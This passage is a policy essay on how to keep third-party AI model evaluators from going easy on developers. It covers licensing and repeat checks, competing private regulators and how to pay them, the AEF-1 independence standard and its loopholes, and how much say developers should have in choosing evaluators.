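A licence deters leniency only if the evaluator is likely to get caught. In the earlier example, the evaluator had a 2 per cent chance of being caught, so it would stay strict only if its future business was worth more than 50 times the extra fee from leniency. Suppose a regulator has another team repeat one in five assessments, and that team finds half of the serious faults the evaluator let through. The chance of getting caught rises to about 10 per cent, and the future business need only be worth ten times the extra fee. If the regulator also imposes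 a fine of five times the extra fee, the future business need only be worth five times that fee.

Kalkar and colleagues propose that an oversight body review a random sample of evaluations, along with high-stakes ones and any that attracted credible complaints. An evaluator whose conclusions lacked support would have to repeat the analysis or do more tests at its own expense. After serious or repeated failures, it would get no new work while the body reviewed its licence.

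They also suggest hiding proficiency tests among an evaluator's ordinary work. For AI, these tests could be deliberately flawed models, as in the 2023 online proposal. A regulator that had planted the flaw would know the right answer, which it seldom does with a real model. This would work best when evaluators test models remotely, since an evaluator inside a developer's offices could easily tell a planted model from the developer's own. These tests also wouldn't show whether the evaluator could find dangers that nobody had thought of.

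Taking away a licence is difficult when there are few evaluators. If a country had only three, suspending one could delay many releases and put pressure on the regulator to relent. The European medical device system developed long queues after it tightened the rules for notified bodies. Smaller penalties, such as fines and compulsory repeat work, are therefore more credible while the market is small.

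### Competing regulators, and how to pay them

*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, makes the best-known case for letting private regulators compete. In their scheme, a government decides what results it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for driverless cars, and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Every AI company has to buy the services of a licensed regulator but may choose which one. The regulators work out the detailed rules and checks, and compete to find better and cheaper ones.

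Hadfield and Clark argue that governments lack the specialist knowledge to write good technical rules for AI, while self-regulation leaves companies unaccountable to the public. Competing regulators would have a reason to invest in new methods, because companies would prefer a regulator that could achieve the required result with less disruption.

A developer choosing a private regulator would also prefer a lenient one. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to judge private regulators by results and remove those that fall short. This could work for car accidents, which are common enough to count. It is much less reassuring for catastrophes, because a lenient regulator could have a perfect record until the first one happened.

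*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses evolutionary game theory to examine how a government should pay such regulators. In the model, companies and regulators gradually adopt the strategies with the highest payoffs. Regulators can choose whether to spend money looking for unsafe behaviour, and companies can adapt their conduct to how hard the regulators look.

The researchers compared a bounty, which a regulator earns only by catching unsafe behaviour, with what they call a vigilant incentive. Under the vigilant incentive, the government pays the regulator unless it finds the regulator missed something it should have caught.

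Suppose careful checking costs a regulator 10 per client and the payment is 100. Companies behave safely under a careful regulator and cut corners under a careless one. Careless regulators catch nothing, but the government discovers 30 per cent of what they miss.

| Form of payment | Careful regulator earns | Careless regulator earns |
|---|---|---|
| Bounty for catching unsafe behaviour | −10 | 0 |
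| Payment unless the government finds a miss | 90 | 70 |

Under the bounty, a careful regulator loses money because it deters its clients from cutting corners and then has nothing to catch. Regulators therefore stop looking, and companies start cutting corners again. Under the vigilant incentive, careful regulators earn more than careless ones, and competition among regulators improves safety. But if the government discovered fewer than 10 per cent of the misses, careless regulators would earn more, so this incentive also depends on repeating some of the evaluators' work.

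The model is a simplification and no government has tried it on AI, but it supports Kalkar and colleagues' rule against paying evaluators more for finding more faults. Gujarat's bonus partly resembled the vigilant incentive, since auditors earned less when the colleges' readings contradicted theirs.

### Independence rules

AI evaluators have begun to write rules for themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum published a standard, AEF-1, in December 2025. According to its *Governance* page, Transluce, itself an evaluator, founded and chairs the forum. Under AEF-1, a developer may not have organisational or financial control over its evaluator. The evaluator must disclose relevant conflicts of interest and publish a policy on them.

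AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter, sets stricter terms for evaluators working inside companies. It says they should not belong to frontier developers, do other significant business with them or take payment that depends on what they find. The forum published the letter on the day Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture, whose joint business with Anthropic seems hard to reconcile with the condition against other significant business. The forum also wants developers to use several evaluators and encourage them to explain where their conclusions differ, which would make a lenient evaluator easier to spot.

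Rules like these can produce useful disclosures. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* reports that 32 per cent of the organisation's 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6 per cent from those of OpenAI employees. These were unrestricted donations, and Transluce took no money from the companies themselves. But anyone reading Transluce's assessment of an Anthropic model would want to know about the donations.

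Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1 is full of loopholes. Its checklist covers evaluation staff who also work for the developer, but not those who have just left it or are discussing a job there. By his account, one member of METR's team was in talks with Anthropic about a job during the November assessment of the company, yet METR could truthfully answer "No" on the checklist. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by contrast, asks authors to declare interests from the previous four years.

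Bak-Coleman also points out that AEF-1 doesn't expressly stop a developer's competitor from controlling the evaluator. OpenAI has engaged Goodfire as an embedded assessor, and Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025. If Anthropic still holds that stake, AEF-1 requires Goodfire to disclose it but doesn't bar it from assessing OpenAI. That conflict might make an evaluator too harsh instead of too lenient, which is no more useful to the public.

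These examples don't show that anyone changed a finding. But several of the gaps would be easy to close, since declaring recent jobs and job offers doesn't exclude anyone from a small field. Bak-Coleman's objection about future access is harder to meet through disclosure, because evaluators would still need the developer to invite them back unless someone else assigned them.

Brundage and colleagues' assurance levels address a different problem, developers presenting a shallow assessment as a thorough one. The levels run from AAL-1, a time-limited audit of particular systems, to AAL-4, continuous checking designed to withstand deception by the company. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) describes the lowest level as involving some outside testing with limited access, much like the evaluations developers use now. Customers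 could use the labels to ask for a certain depth of audit and to compare audits of the same depth. But the labels don't measure strictness, so a lenient evaluator with excellent access could carry out a high-level audit and still excuse what it found.

### How much choice should developers keep?

There are good reasons to let a developer keep some choice of evaluator. It may know better than a committee would which evaluators can test a particular risk, such as a model's ability to help design a virus. The Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) argues that outside assessors can supplement a developer's expertise as well as check its claims, and a developer is well placed to know what expertise it lacks.

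Letting developers choose their evaluator can also save time. If companies release a new model every two months, a month of bidding would take up half the time between releases. An evaluator that already knows the developer's systems can start at once, and engineers may speak more openly to people they trust. A new evaluator with a better method also needs someone willing to try it. A committee that rewards past performance may keep choosing established evaluators, although Kalkar and colleagues would set aside money for newcomers.

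These are mainly reasons to let developers choose *additional* evaluators, and weaker reasons to let them choose the one whose approval the law requires. A fund could get some of the same benefits by assigning evaluators for two or three years at a time and checking their expertise in advance.

It could also offer a limited choice. Suppose one evaluator in five is lenient, and the developer knows which ones are.

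| How the evaluator gets the job | Chance that it is lenient |
|---|---|
| Random assignment | 20% |
| The developer rejects one of three random candidates, and a lottery decides between the other two | 30% |
| The developer picks one of three random candidates | 49% |
| The developer picks from ten random candidates | 89% |

Letting the developer reject one candidate therefore adds much less risk than letting it pick from the same three. But the table assumes evaluators keep their standards fixed. If strict evaluators noticed that developers kept rejecting them, some would become more lenient, and the share of lenient ones would rise above one in five. The fund could discourage this by requiring developers to give a specific reason for each rejection, such as a conflict of interest, and by repeating some evaluations.
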